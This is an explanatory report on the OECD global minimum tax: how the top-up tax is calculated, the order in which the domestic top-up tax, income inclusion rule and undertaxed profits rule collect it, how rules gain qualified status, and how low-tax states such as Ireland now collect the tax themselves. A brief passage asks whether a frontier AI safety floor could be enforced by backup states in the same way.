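# The order of the OECD global minimum tax rules, and whether a frontier AI safety floor could be enforced the same way

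## Why a minimum tax needs a backup collector

The global minimum tax is a set of rules meant to make large multinational companies pay at least 15% tax on their profits in each country where they operate, after an allowance for staff and physical assets. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, brokered the rules among some 140 governments, and the first states began to apply them in 2024. Tax officials often call the rules Pillar Two because they were the second half of a larger package.

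Each state writes the minimum tax rules into its own law and collects the tax itself, because there is no world tax office to do it. Unusually, when one state taxes a company's profits below the minimum, another state may collect the difference.

### How profit ends up in low-tax subsidiaries

A multinational is legally a group of separate companies. A parent company owns subsidiaries in various countries, and each country taxes the profit its local subsidiary reports. Because these companies trade with one another, the group has considerable control over where its profit appears.

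Suppose a subsidiary in a country with a 25% tax rate sells €100 million of medicine at a cost of €40 million. It would normally owe €15 million in tax on its €60 million profit. But if a sister company in a country with no corporate tax owns the patent and charges a €50 million royalty, the subsidiary reports only €10 million of profit and owes €2.5 million, even though no factory or laboratory has moved.

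*Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, by Gidron, Wier and Zucman, describes three ways corporate groups shift profits to low-tax countries. They can charge subsidiaries royalties on patents, trademarks and algorithms, set the prices of goods and services that subsidiaries sell each other, or have a subsidiary in a high-tax country borrow from one in a low-tax country and deduct the interest. Tax authorities are supposed to police this with the arm's-length principle, which requires related companies to charge each other what unrelated companies would. Many authorities lack the staff to enforce it, and the right price may be unclear for a patent or an algorithm that its owner never sells to unrelated companies.

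Gidron and colleagues estimate that companies shifted $1,038 billion to tax havens in 2023, or 34% of all profits booked outside the headquarters country, up from 4% in 1975. They compare profits with wages. In Ireland, foreign-owned companies reported profits of 667% of their wage bill in 2023, while the figure for local companies was around 50% in the 2015 data. The method treats the excess as shifted profit. This is a strong assumption, because foreign-owned companies could be in more profitable lines of business. But two of the three economists and a co-author found in earlier work on the 2015 data that differences in industry, capital and research spending did not explain the gap. The resulting loss to governments equals 7.6% of the world's corporate tax receipts.

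Large groups' country-by-country tax reports provide similar evidence. According to the OECD's *Corporate tax revenues remain elevated while tax rates stabilise* (2026), mismatches between where groups report profit and where they have staff and assets remain much larger in investment hubs than elsewhere.

### Why states cut tax, and why they hesitate to act alone

Many governments have cut their corporate tax rates to attract or keep profit. According to OECD figures, the average statutory rate fell from 28.0% in 2000 to 21.7% in 2019, and 11 jurisdictions had no corporate tax or a zero rate in 2025. The average has barely changed since 2019, about five years before any state applied the global minimum tax. The tax therefore cannot have directly stopped the decline, though governments may have held back from further cuts because they expected the tax.

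A state's aims in tax competition depend on its position. *The Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Tax Competition* (Devereux and Vella, 2023) describes large, rich countries with high tax rates and many parent companies, which worry mainly that profit and activity will leave. Small countries that import capital want to attract factories and offices, or in some cases mainly profit on paper, while giving up as little revenue as possible. In the long run, competition works against these small countries, because when one cuts its rate, the others come under pressure to follow. If they all reach zero, none has an advantage over the others or collects any revenue from the tax.

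Poorer countries face this pressure from companies as well as from their neighbours. The OECD's *Programme of Work* for the tax negotiations (2019) cited evidence that developing countries often grant tax incentives because businesses press for them, and studies suggesting that some of those incentives do nothing to attract investment.

A parent company's home country can remove much of the incentive for such cuts. Devereux and Vella give an example in which a company from country A earns $100 in either B or C, both of which charge 15%. Country A also charges 15% but gives credit for tax paid abroad, so it collects nothing. If C cuts its rate to 10%, A collects the missing $5. The company still pays $15, so C has given up revenue without becoming more attractive.

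The United States tried something like this in 2017. Until then, US companies owed tax on most foreign earnings only when they brought the money home, and many left it abroad. Center Forward's *The “GILTI” Truth* (2025) explains that Congress replaced that system with a minimum tax on "global intangible low-taxed income" (GILTI), which applied a headline rate of 10.5% to almost all the foreign earnings of US-headquartered companies in the year they earned them. Companies with headquarters elsewhere did not owe it.

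The US minimum tax may well have worked on the companies it covered. Gidron and colleagues find that US multinationals booked more than half of their foreign profits in tax havens in 2018 and 41% in 2023. For multinationals from other countries, the share rose from 27% to 31%. The comparison is only suggestive, because the law that created the minimum tax also cut the US corporate rate from 35% to 21%, which also reduced the incentive to shift profits abroad.

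If a country adopts a minimum tax alone, companies can escape it, because the tax attaches to the parent company and parent companies can move. A group headquartered in a country with a minimum tax pays more than a rival headquartered in a country without one. It can respond by selling itself to a foreign rival or through an inversion, a restructuring that puts a new parent company in another country on top of the old group. Congress evidently saw this danger in 2017. The law that created the US minimum tax also contained several provisions to discourage inversions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Expatriation, Inversions, and Mergers* (2019).

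In *Relocation of headquarters and international taxation* (2011), Voget found that about 6% of multinationals moved their headquarters to another country between 1997 and 2007, and compared 140 that moved with 1,943 that stayed. In the working-paper version, *Headquarter relocations and international taxation* (2010), Voget estimated that an extra 10 percentage points of home-country tax on profits brought home would raise the share of groups relocating by 2.2 percentage points, or more than a third. Groups owed that tax only when they brought profits home, so the estimate applies loosely at best to a tax they owe every year. But Voget also found more relocations after states introduced rules for taxing certain profits of foreign subsidiaries directly, and those rules closely resemble a minimum tax.

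Losing a headquarters in this sense may do less harm than politicians suggest. Marian (2015) argues in *Home-Country Effects of Corporate Inversions* that the evidence does not show jobs, research and investment following a company's tax residence abroad. But under a minimum tax, the headquarters state's claim on foreign profits depends on the parent's tax residence, so the state loses that revenue when the residence moves, even if every employee stays.

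If only the parent's state collects a tax, a group can escape it by moving the parent. Escaping is much harder if any state where the group has a subsidiary may collect what the parent's state does not, because the group would then also have to pull its real business out of all those states. In its 2020 blueprint, *Tax Challenges Arising from Digitalisation*, the OECD secretariat said one purpose of the backup rule was to reduce the incentive for tax-driven inversions, in which a group moves its parent abroad to lower its tax.

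The blueprint also let other states collect tax on undertaxed profit that a company earned in its headquarters state. It already acknowledged that letting foreign governments tax a country's own companies on their domestic profit raised difficulties of policy and design.

### From proposal to law

The OECD talks turned to a minimum tax in January 2019. By May, the OECD had sketched two linked rules, one for parent companies' states and one for states from which payments flowed to low-taxed affiliates. It had also sketched a priority rule to keep two states from taxing the same profit.

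Governments disagreed about the purpose of the tax. Some wanted only to stop groups from separating profit from the activity that earned it. Others objected to very low taxation as such, even where a company had a real factory in the low-tax country. The compromise was an allowance for payroll and tangible assets, which leaves states some room to compete for real investment. According to Devereux and Vella, the stated aim in official papers from 2019 was to halt a "harmful race to the bottom", but it later became to make companies pay a minimum level of tax. These aims differ because a company can pay its full 15% to the state where its parent is based while the country where it earned the profit collects nothing.

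On 8 October 2021, 136 members of the negotiating group agreed to a deal. RegFollower (2021) reported that Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka stayed out. The Model Rules followed on 20 December, as a template for states to copy into national law, with about 45 pages plus definitions. They contained a fairly important late addition, a tax that let the low-tax state collect the shortfall itself.

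The 2021 deal called for national laws in 2022 and a start in 2023, with the backup rule following a year later. Governments ran about a year late. EU member states unanimously approved *Council Directive (EU) 2022/2523* (2022) in December 2022. According to the accounting firm EY (2022), the rule for parent companies' states would cover fiscal years starting on or after 31 December 2023, and the backup rule would cover those starting on or after 31 December 2024. Britain and Japan were among the other early adopters, and Gidron and colleagues count more than 36 countries applying the minimum tax in 2024. The United States, whose 2017 tax was the forerunner, never joined them. In January 2026 it won an exemption for its own corporate groups from everything except the taxes that low-tax states collect for themselves, as the law firm A&O Shearman describes in *The side-by-side package and the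 global minimum tax*.

### Who is covered, and what states agreed to

The rules cover groups with some foreign presence and consolidated annual revenue of at least €750 million. They exclude government bodies, non-profits and pension funds. Most companies fall below the revenue threshold, but large multinationals paid on average 44.5% of corporate tax revenue in 2023 across the 60 jurisdictions with data, according to the OECD.

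Three rules determine who collects the top-up tax, which is the shortfall below 15%. A domestic top-up tax lets the state where the undertaxed profit arises collect the shortfall first. The income inclusion rule (IIR) lets a parent company's state collect it on that company's undertaxed foreign subsidiaries. The undertaxed profits rule (UTPR) lets other states where the group operates collect whatever remains after the first two rules.

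No state has to adopt any of the three rules. The OECD's *Statement on a Two-Pillar Solution to Address the Tax Challenges* (2021) gives them the status of a "common approach". A state that adopts them must apply them consistently with the agreed model. Every member, whether or not it adopts them, accepts that others may apply them and accepts the order in which the rules collect tax.

That second commitment matters most. A government that signed the statement could keep its corporate tax at zero without breaking a promise, but it would have agreed in advance not to object when another country taxed the profits in question. The 2020 blueprint, however, observed that only a multilateral convention could make the co-ordination of the rules legally binding, and the 2021 statement promised only to consider one. The directive is binding law for EU member states, but elsewhere acceptance rests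 on a political understanding that a new government can repudiate.

### A floor without an enforcer

Supporters of the design say it does more than stop inversions. They see it as a self-enforcing floor, meaning a minimum standard that each state has its own reasons to apply once enough others do, without a central enforcer. If other states will tax a company's profits up to 15% anyway, a low-tax state gains little by leaving them untaxed and may as well collect the tax itself. A headquarters state that declines to apply the minimum tax likewise leaves revenue for others without sparing its companies the tax. In late 2021, Pascal Saint-Amans, then the OECD's head of tax, said of the countries still outside the deal, "We don't need them," in an interview that Devereux and Vella cite.

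Much depends on the condition "once enough others apply it". Saint-Amans thought the deal already had its critical mass of large countries. Devereux and Vella assume one, which is reasonable for studying how the rules work once they are in operation but does not explain why the first dozen states would adopt them. A state may also be unwilling to act as backup collector when the company's home country is powerful and objects, since doing so may raise little revenue and cause a serious dispute.

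A similar problem arises with the most capable AI systems, which a few companies in a few states develop and sell to most of the world. A developer's home state, where it is based and does most of its training and research, is the natural place to regulate it, but that state may decline, perhaps because it fears driving the company away or falling behind a rival. The states where people buy and use the systems, or deployment-market states, then live with risks they had no part in controlling. Suppose governments had agreed on a frontier AI safety floor, a minimum set of safety duties for the developers of the most capable models. If a home state did not enforce it, could deployment-market states do so in some agreed order, and would each have its own reasons to act? Tax is easier to enforce this way because a state can collect another state's missing tax as money from a subsidiary in its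 own territory, but it has no equally simple way to make up for a safety test that a developer never ran in a laboratory abroad.

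## How the shortfall is calculated and which state collects it

Every state that adopts the Model Rules calculates the missing tax with the same formulas, so tax offices in different countries should arrive at the same figure. The order of the three rules then determines which state may collect the tax.

The formulas come from the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from Digitalisation of the Economy* (2021), which contains the Model Rules. In a hypothetical example, a corporate group's ultimate parent, the company that no other company controls, has its headquarters in state H. The group has one subsidiary in a low-tax state, L, and others in M and N, where taxes are higher. In one year the L subsidiary earns €1,000 million and pays €50 million in tax.

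### From profit to top-up tax

A state can have a headline tax rate of 15% and still exempt most of a company's income, so the Model Rules measure profit from the group's financial accounts, normally under the accounting standard that the ultimate parent uses for the whole group. The group then makes a fixed list of adjustments. For example, it excludes most dividends, many gains on shares in other companies, and most income from international shipping. It may not deduct bribes, or fines of €50,000 or more, and it must value cross-border deals between its own companies at arm's-length prices.

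The group also adds up the taxes on that profit and adjusts the total. Many of the adjustments are for differences in timing between the accounts and the tax bill. The group cannot raise its rate by recording taxes that it never pays. If more than €1 million of the current tax recorded for a year is still unpaid three years later, the group must recalculate that year's rate without the unpaid sum.

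Groups make this calculation country by country, pooling all their companies in each country. A heavily taxed shop in country L can therefore offset a lightly taxed patent company in L, but high taxes in country M cannot make up for low taxes in L.

| Step | Formula | Result in state L |
|---|---|---|
| Effective tax rate | Taxes ÷ profit | 50 ÷ 1,000 = 5% |
| Top-up percentage | 15% − effective tax rate | 15% − 5% = 10% |
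| Excess profit | Profit − substance carve-out | 1,000 − 400 = 600 |
| Top-up tax | Top-up percentage × excess profit | 10% × 600 = 60 |
| Amount left for other states | Top-up tax − domestic top-up tax | 0 if L collects the 60 itself, otherwise 60 |

The full formula also includes any extra tax found when a group recalculates an earlier year. If the effective tax rate is 15% or higher, there is normally no top-up tax, and the group gets nothing back for any tax it paid above 15%.

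The group's total tax on its profit in L is 110, including the 50 it has already paid. That is 11%, below the 15% minimum, because the rules use the whole profit to find the effective tax rate but charge the missing percentage only on excess profit. A company with many staff and a lot of equipment can therefore pay well under 15%. If the carve-out is as large as the profit, the company owes no top-up tax for that year, even in a state with no corporate tax.

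The carve-out is a percentage of payroll plus a percentage of the book value of tangible assets in the country. Payroll includes social security contributions and pay for contractors who work under the group's direction. Tangible assets include buildings, machinery, leased equipment and natural resources, but not property the group holds for sale or rent. Patents and trademarks add nothing, so a subsidiary that does little except own a patent has almost no carve-out.

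Both percentages fall each year until 2033, when they settle at 5%. For fiscal years that begin in 2026, they are 9.4% of payroll and 7.4% of tangible assets. Suppose the L subsidiary has a payroll of 5,000 and tangible assets of 3,000. At 5%, its carve-out is 250 plus 150, which gives the 400 in the example. At the 2026 percentages, the carve-out would be 692 and the top-up tax would be only 30.8.

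How much a tax credit lowers the effective tax rate depends on how the rules classify it. Suppose a company has a profit of 1,000 and a tax bill of 150 before a credit of 50. If the credit counts as a reduction in tax, the rate is 100 ÷ 1,000, or 10%. If it counts as extra income, the rate is 150 ÷ 1,050, or about 14.3%. The Model Rules allow the second, more generous treatment for refundable credits that the state must pay in cash or its equivalent within four years. A subsidy in that form lowers the effective tax rate much less than an ordinary tax break that costs the state the same.

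A group may skip the calculation and treat its top-up tax in a country as zero if, over three years, its revenue there averages less than €10 million and its profit less than €1 million. According to EY's *OECD releases Side-by-Side Package on Pillar Two Global Minimum Tax* (2026), groups can generally use a simplified calculation for larger operations from 2027, and can skip the full calculation in any country where the simplified one gives a rate of at least 15%.

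### Collection by the low-tax state or a parent's state

L has the first right to collect the 60, through a domestic top-up tax. Other states must then give full credit for what the group owes L under that tax. The OECD's *Pillar Two model rules in a nutshell* presents this credit as a way to preserve a state's primary right to tax its own income.

If L has no such tax, H may collect the top-up tax under the income inclusion rule. H has no authority over the subsidiary in L, so it charges the parent company in H. The parent pays in proportion to its share of the subsidiary's profit. If it owns the whole subsidiary, it pays all 60, and if it owns 80%, it pays 48.

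In the second case no state collects the other 12, the part attributable to outside shareholders, because the Model Rules set the backstop to zero for a subsidiary once an IIR covers the parent's whole stake in it. A domestic top-up tax in L would have taken the full 60, and so would the backstop if no IIR had applied. For partly owned subsidiaries, the order therefore affects how much the group pays as well as which state receives it.

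If H has not adopted an IIR either, the claim moves down the chain of ownership to the next parent company whose state has one. For instance, if the parent in H owned the L subsidiary through a holding company in M, and M had an IIR, M would collect the 60. M's IIR does not apply if a controlling company further up the chain has to apply a recognised IIR. The OECD called this the top-down approach in its 2020 blueprint. The approach was meant to stop two states from applying an IIR to the same stake in the same profit.

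An intermediate parent is an exception if people or companies outside the group hold more than 20% of it. It pays its share first, even when the ultimate parent also has to apply an IIR, and the ultimate parent then subtracts what the intermediate parent has paid. The outside shareholders therefore bear part of the tax, which they would escape if only the company at the top paid.

The IIR does not normally cover low-taxed profit in the headquarters state, H. H's own IIR does not cover it because a parent applies the rule only to companies outside its own state. Other states' IIRs rarely do because a company applies the rule only to companies it owns, and foreign subsidiaries rarely own companies in H.

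Suppose generous tax credits bring the group's effective tax rate in H down to 8%. H can collect the shortfall through a domestic top-up tax. If it does not, only other states can collect it, through the backstop. An IIR in H would not protect H's companies from this, because an IIR turns off the backstop only for subsidiaries to which a parent must apply the IIR.

### How the backstop divides the rest

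The undertaxed profits rule applies last. In 2020 the OECD expected it to be used fairly rarely, because a state applying an IIR to a company higher in the ownership chain than the low-taxed company would normally collect the shortfall first.

Suppose that L has no domestic top-up tax, H has no IIR, and the companies in M and N do not own the one in L. If M and N both have a UTPR, they share the 60 by a formula:

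State's share = 50% × (employees in the state ÷ employees in all UTPR states) + 50% × (tangible assets in the state ÷ tangible assets in all UTPR states)

The formula counts only the group's own employees and assets, and only those in states with a recognised UTPR in force. If M has 75% of these employees and 50% of the assets, its share is half of 75% plus half of 50%, or 62.5%. M therefore takes 37.5 and N takes 22.5.

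If N has no UTPR, its employees and assets are left out of the formula. M's share rises to 100% and it collects all 60, so the group pays no less than if N had a UTPR. In principle, a state with only ten of the group's employees could be entitled to the whole amount if it were the only one with a UTPR, although it might need many years to collect it from a small local subsidiary.

| Rules in force | L collects | H collects | M collects | N collects |
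|---|---|---|---|---|
| L has a domestic top-up tax | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L has none, H has an IIR | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither L nor H acts, M and N have a UTPR | 0 | 0 | 37.5 | 22.5 |
| Neither L nor H acts, only M has a UTPR | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| No state has a rule that applies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formula differs considerably from the one in the 2020 blueprint, where UTPR stood for "undertaxed payments rule". The blueprint divided the tax according to payments between companies in the group. The tax went first to states whose local companies made deductible payments to the low-taxed subsidiary, in proportion to those payments. Any remainder went to states whose companies paid more to the rest of the group than they received from it. The payments also capped how much a state could charge.

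Under that version, if only the N subsidiary had paid royalties to L, N would have had the first claim and M might have received nothing. Tying the rule to payments gave it a familiar justification, because N would have been recovering tax on profit that had left N. Under the final formula, M can collect even if its local subsidiary has never dealt with the one in L. This makes the backstop harder to avoid, but it is also harder to defend as protection of M's own tax base.

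Counting employees and tangible assets also makes the allocation harder to manipulate. A group can move a patent or reroute a royalty with a few contracts, but it would have to move people or factories to change M's share.

#### Turning a share into cash

M has no power over the L subsidiary or the parent in H, so it charges the group's companies in M. The Model Rules let it do this by refusing tax deductions or by making an "equivalent adjustment" under its own law. If M taxes profit at 25%, refusing 150 in deductions raises the local subsidiary's taxable profit by 150 and its tax by 37.5. If N's rate is 20%, N has to refuse 112.5 in deductions to collect its 22.5.

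States have wide freedom to choose which deductions to refuse. International Tax Review's *Top 20 questions and answers on new GloBE Model Rules Commentary* lists payments to other companies in the group, payments to outsiders, depreciation and even notional expenses. But the refusal has to make the subsidiary pay more tax in cash. If the subsidiary has a tax loss of 200 and M refuses 150 of deductions, the loss shrinks to 50 and M still collects nothing, so M must carry its claim forward to later years.

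While M carries its claim forward, it usually gets no share of new top-up tax. Suppose it has not collected its 37.5 by the following year, when the L subsidiary again produces a top-up tax of 60. M's employees and assets drop out of the formula, and N takes all 60. M keeps its claim to the old 37.5 and returns to the formula for later years once it has collected the whole sum. If every UTPR state is in M's position, the exclusion does not apply and they divide the new amount in the usual way.

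This provision gives M a reason to collect promptly, because N benefits if M delays. It also prevents a state from sheltering a group for more than a year by claiming a share of the tax and never charging it. But the test is whether cash tax has resulted, so a state that tries to collect but gets nothing because the local subsidiary is making losses is excluded from the allocation, just like a state that did not try.

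M also needs information about the group's operations in L, which L and H may not want to provide. The Model Rules therefore require each of the group's companies in an adopting state to file a standard return covering the whole group. The return contains the figures needed to calculate the effective tax rate in each country and divide any top-up tax. A company in M is excused if the ultimate parent, or another company chosen by the group, has filed the return in a state that exchanges such returns with M. If H refuses to exchange information, M can still demand the figures from a company in M. Groups have 15 months after the end of the fiscal year to file, or 18 months in the first year.

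#### Limits on the backstop

The UTPR does not apply to some groups and some profits. A group at an early stage of foreign expansion is exempt for up to five years if it operates in no more than six countries and has no more than €50 million of tangible assets outside its main country.

Profit in headquarters states received a temporary exemption in July 2023. Under this transitional safe harbour, the UTPR amount for a headquarters state is zero if the state's corporate tax rate is at least 20%, according to OECDPillars' *The Under Taxed Payments Rule*. The test uses the statutory rate, so it protects a group even if credits have brought its effective tax rate far below 15%. The safe harbour covers fiscal years that begin by the end of 2025 and end before 31 December 2026. According to EY (2026), the OECD extended it slightly in May 2026 for companies with a 53-week fiscal year, which may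 end as late as 3 January 2027.

The January 2026 package that exempted US groups from the IIR and UTPR also contains a narrower exemption for headquarters profit. According to EY, a group whose headquarters state has an eligible domestic tax regime can choose to exempt its profit in that state from the UTPR. The UTPR can still apply to the group's low-taxed profit in other countries.

### How a state's rule comes to count

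The order works because a state with a later claim turns off its own rule, or collects less under it, when a state with an earlier claim has acted. Other states subtract what the group owes under L's domestic top-up tax. If that tax also meets the conditions for a safe harbour, they treat the top-up tax for L as zero and need not repeat the calculation. M turns off its rule if the parent has to apply an IIR, without waiting to see whether H has received the money.

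M therefore relies heavily on the quality of H's law. If H has enacted an IIR but does not enforce it, and M switches off its UTPR anyway, no state collects the 60. If H does enforce its IIR but M refuses to recognise it, the group could pay both states on the same profit. The OECD's *Qualified Status under the Global Minimum Tax* (2025) says that coordination depends on every adopting state recognising which rules are "qualified".

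To qualify, a state's rule must be equivalent to the corresponding part of the Model Rules, and the state must administer it with consistent results. The state also may not provide benefits related to the rule. Otherwise, L could collect 60 in top-up tax and give the group a grant of 40 for having paid it. Other states would then give credit for 60, although the group was only 20 worse off.

Governments chose a common peer review rather than leaving each state to judge all the others. Otherwise, fifty states would have had to read one another's laws, and they would sometimes have disagreed. In a full review, the members of the negotiating group examine whether a state's legislation produces the same outcomes as the Model Rules, then monitor how the state applies it. They could not finish full reviews of all the laws that took effect in 2024, so that year they agreed on a fast track, which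 the OECD's *Global minimum tax* (2025) describes as a temporary substitute.

The fast track begins when a state self-certifies that its law achieves the results of the key provisions and sends the OECD secretariat a description of the law's main features. The law can still be a draft, and minor inconsistencies are acceptable if the state is likely to correct them within an agreed time. The secretariat passes the description to all members, including those that have not adopted the minimum tax, and any of them may raise questions. If no one does, or if the state answers the questions satisfactorily, its rule receives transitional qualified status.

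Refusing that status is much harder than granting it. Members can refuse it only by "consensus minus one", which presumably means that the state under discussion cannot block the decision alone but could with a single ally. If members cannot agree, the state's self-certification stands, although the state can expect an earlier full review. This leniency made a quick start possible, but it also means that the switch-off has so far depended largely on states' own descriptions of their laws.

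Transitional status applies from the date the law takes effect until the full review is complete. The review should start within two years of the law taking effect, which for the first laws meant around the beginning of 2026. A state can also lose the status if the review does not start on time or if the state amends its law so that it no longer qualifies.

Loss of status is not retroactive. In the OECD's example, a status expires on 31 December 2026, and a group whose fiscal year began on 1 April 2026 can rely on it until 31 March 2027. This is fair to companies, which could otherwise face a second tax bill for a year they thought was settled. It also lets a state with a defective law keep its place in the order, and any revenue that came with it, until the reviewers finish.

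The OECD publishes the results in a central record. The first version, in the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2025), covered IIRs, domestic top-up taxes and the safe harbour attached to the domestic taxes. RegFollower reported that by May 2026, 44 jurisdictions had completed the process for their IIR and 50 for their domestic top-up tax. The latest additions were the domestic top-up taxes of the Bahamas, Kuwait, Oman and Kenya. Kenya had stayed out of the 2021 deal.

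The OECD's *Central record of legislation with transitional qualified status* explains that a state may be missing because it has not started or completed the process, so a missing entry does not prove that the state's rule has failed. The same page lists states whose tax systems exempt their groups under the side-by-side arrangement, so far only the United States. Tax offices can therefore use one list to check both when another state's minimum tax takes priority over theirs and when they must leave a foreign group's profits to a different system.

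The central record does not always take effect automatically in national law. In Australia, a minister must issue a notice identifying the foreign domestic top-up taxes that have safe-harbour status, and OECDPillars' *IIRs and DMTTs that don’t yet Qualify Under the OECD January 2025* concludes that the OECD's list has no direct effect there. OECDPillars' *Norway Pillar Two Filing Guide* notes that Germany published a draft regulation in April 2026 with its own list of states whose IIRs, UTPRs and domestic top-up taxes qualify. A group that wants to know whether L's tax will prevent a second charge may therefore have to check the law in H, M and N as well as the central record.

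## Why low-tax states now collect the tax themselves, and how they still compete

Ireland, Singapore, Guernsey and other states that had long attracted companies with low taxes now charge large multinationals a domestic top-up tax. They lose little by this, because other governments would otherwise collect the money.

### A late change in who collects first

Under the 2020 blueprint, the parent company's state would normally have collected the top-up tax. That December, the Tax Justice Network, Oxfam and other campaigners objected that this order discriminated against developing countries, since most multinationals have their headquarters in rich ones. Noked (2022) notes in *The Case for Domestic Minimum Taxes on Multinationals* that a low-tax state also could not be sure that introducing its own minimum tax would stop other states from charging their top-up tax, so the company might have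 paid twice.

The Model Rules of December 2021 removed that doubt by requiring other states to give full credit for a domestic top-up tax. In *Pillar 2* (2022), Devereux, Vella and Wardell-Burrus pointed out that this in effect changed the order of the rules and therefore the distribution of the revenue. Devereux and Vella say that no public document had discussed the tax before then. Either negotiators had already agreed on it in October and left a main feature of the deal out of their public statement, or 136 governments accepted the deal before they knew who would collect much of the revenue.

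Governments quickly saw the appeal of a domestic top-up tax. Two days after the Model Rules appeared, the European Commission proposed a directive that gave member states the option of such a tax, which it presented as a way to preserve their sovereignty. Britain's headline rate was already above 15%, but reliefs could still bring the tax rate on some companies' profits below the minimum. The British government said in a consultation paper that a domestic top-up tax would bring in revenue without raising the total tax on companies operating there.

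Noked expected that if most states did the same, the other two rules would become a rarely used backstop. The legal scholar Wei Cui goes further and argues that domestic top-up taxes undermine the IIR.

### What a tax cut now costs

Devereux and Vella give the best-known analysis of the low-tax state's position, using a numerical example. Two states, X and Y, compete for an investment that will earn $1,000 a year. Both have a 15% corporation tax, so the investing group would pay $150 in either. The carve-out is $400, leaving $600 of excess profit. X then considers cutting its corporation tax to zero.

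Without a minimum tax, X would give up $150 and the group would save $150. The table shows how these amounts change under three versions of the minimum tax. Governments adopted the last version.

| Design | X gives up | Group saves | X still collects | Headquarters state collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum tax | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum tax with no carve-out and no domestic top-up tax | 150 | 0 | 0 | 150 |
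| Carve-out, but no domestic top-up tax | 150 | 60 | 0 | 90 |
| Carve-out and domestic top-up tax | 60 | 60 | 90 | 0 |

Without the carve-out, the cut saves the group nothing, because the headquarters state collects every dollar that X gives up. The carve-out lets X offer the group a benefit again, but X loses $150 to save the group $60, or $2.50 for every dollar of benefit. The headquarters state collects the other $90.

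The domestic top-up tax lets X keep that $90. X has no reason to collect less, because another state would collect the difference and the group would pay the same. A state that already taxes less than this can raise its tax to $90 without becoming less attractive to investors. Devereux and Vella conclude that the domestic top-up tax put an effective floor under what low-tax states themselves collect. Without it, the rules would have put a floor only under what companies pay.

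But the domestic top-up tax also made it cheaper to cut taxes down to that floor. As X cuts its tax from $150 to $90, each dollar it gives up saves the group a dollar, as it did before the minimum tax existed. A government that was unwilling to give up $2.50 for each dollar the group saved may well be willing to give up $1.

This argument assumes that another state would collect the $90 if the low-tax state did not, as the headquarters state does in the example through its IIR. The assumption is weaker for US groups because they are exempt from the IIR and UTPR. If a low-tax state stopped charging them its domestic top-up tax, other states could not use those two rules to collect the money, although the US tax on foreign profits might take some of it. The US tax gives credit for domestic top-up taxes (KPMG, 2026), so a company that pays less abroad may owe more at home.

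### The level of the floor

The floor in the example is 15% of excess profit, which comes to 9% of total profit. A state that taxes total profit at 15% is therefore above the floor, and at a disadvantage against a rival that charges only 9%.

A state also cannot reach the minimum by charging an ordinary corporation tax on excess profit alone. If X taxed the $600 at 15%, it would collect $90, and the group's effective tax rate would be 9%. That is six percentage points below the minimum, so the group would owe another 6% of $600, or $36, and pay $126 in all. The group pays least when X has no corporation tax and relies entirely on the top-up tax.

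This gives some states a reason to cut their ordinary rate just to stay as attractive to investors as before. In another of Devereux and Vella's examples, an investment would earn $1,200 in Y, which charges 25%, or $1,000 in X, which charges 10%, leaving the group with $900 after tax either way. A minimum tax with a $500 carve-out would add $25 in top-up tax in X. The group would then have only $875 left there and would prefer Y. X can win the investment back by halving its corporation tax rate to 5%. It would then collect $50 in corporation tax and $50 in top-up tax, the same $100 it collected before the minimum tax.

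The swap is harder to carry out in practice. To match Y, X would need a rate of 2.5% for a group with a carve-out of $400 and 8.75% for one with $800, but it has to choose a single rate for all of them. For a group with a carve-out of $300, X could not match Y even with a zero rate. X may also be unable to limit the cut to large multinationals. Smaller companies owe no top-up tax, so X would not recover the revenue it lost by cutting their rate.

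How far the floor falls below 15% depends on how large carve-outs are in practice. Devereux and Vella cite a 2023 study by Devereux, Paraknewitz and Simmler that estimated this from European companies' accounts. For the average company, the carve-out would equal about 57% of profit in the first year of the rules and 41% after ten years. It would cover a smaller share of all the companies' combined profit, 37% at first and 23% after ten years, because very profitable companies earn much of that total and tend to have few staff and assets for each dollar they earn. Once the carve-out percentages stop changing, the floor would therefore be about 9% of profit for the average company and 11.5% overall.

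The floor can also be zero. A company with $5,000 of payroll and tangible assets and a carve-out of $250 must pay at least $112.50 if it earns $1,000. If it earns $200, the carve-out covers the whole profit, and a state can offer to tax it at zero. The minimum tax therefore does little to limit competition for ordinary factories, although it considerably limits competition for patents and other highly profitable business.

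### Adoption and revenue by late 2026

Noked predicted in 2022 that Hong Kong, Singapore and other financial centres with plenty of real business would gain from a domestic top-up tax. They had little to gain from letting foreign governments tax their largest companies, and they could keep their low rates for everyone else. Switzerland was already considering such a tax. Offshore centres with little real activity had less reason to adopt one, because it would give companies a stronger reason to leave, and other countries could still try to tax the profits booked there under older anti-avoidance rules. Noked suggested that the centres that declined to adopt the tax would probably be the ones with nothing but paper profits.

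The first half of the prediction came true. Switzerland introduced its tax in 2024, and Singapore and Hong Kong followed in 2025. Under the Model Rules, a group with a calendar fiscal year has until mid-2027 to file its first return for 2025, so Singapore and Hong Kong could have collected little by late 2026.

In 2024, Ireland introduced a top-up tax that brought large groups up to the minimum rate, and kept its 12.5% rate for smaller companies. *More Revenue and More Concentration* (Cronin, 2025), a paper for the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, estimates that such a tax would have raised corporation tax receipts by an average of 18% between 2018 and 2022. An 18% increase on the €28.1 billion that Ireland collected in 2024 would be about €5 billion a year. The estimate does not account for companies or other countries changing their behaviour.

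The first returns were due on 30 June 2026, according to Revenue, the Irish tax authority. The finance ministry attributed about €1.1 billion of July's corporation tax receipts to the new rate, Hiru News (2026) reported. In December the finance minister, Simon Harris, forecast that the top-up tax would raise €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). By comparison, corporation tax raised €32.9 billion in 2025, before any top-up payments and excluding receipts from a one-off court ruling, according to the Department of Finance's *Tax revenues robust in 2025 and sustained investment in public services*.

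The minimum tax is only part of the reason for Ireland's high corporation tax receipts. Receipts reached a record €10.8 billion in November 2026 alone, and The Irish Times' *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through* (2026) linked the strong month to better than expected earnings in the technology sector as well as to the top-up rate.

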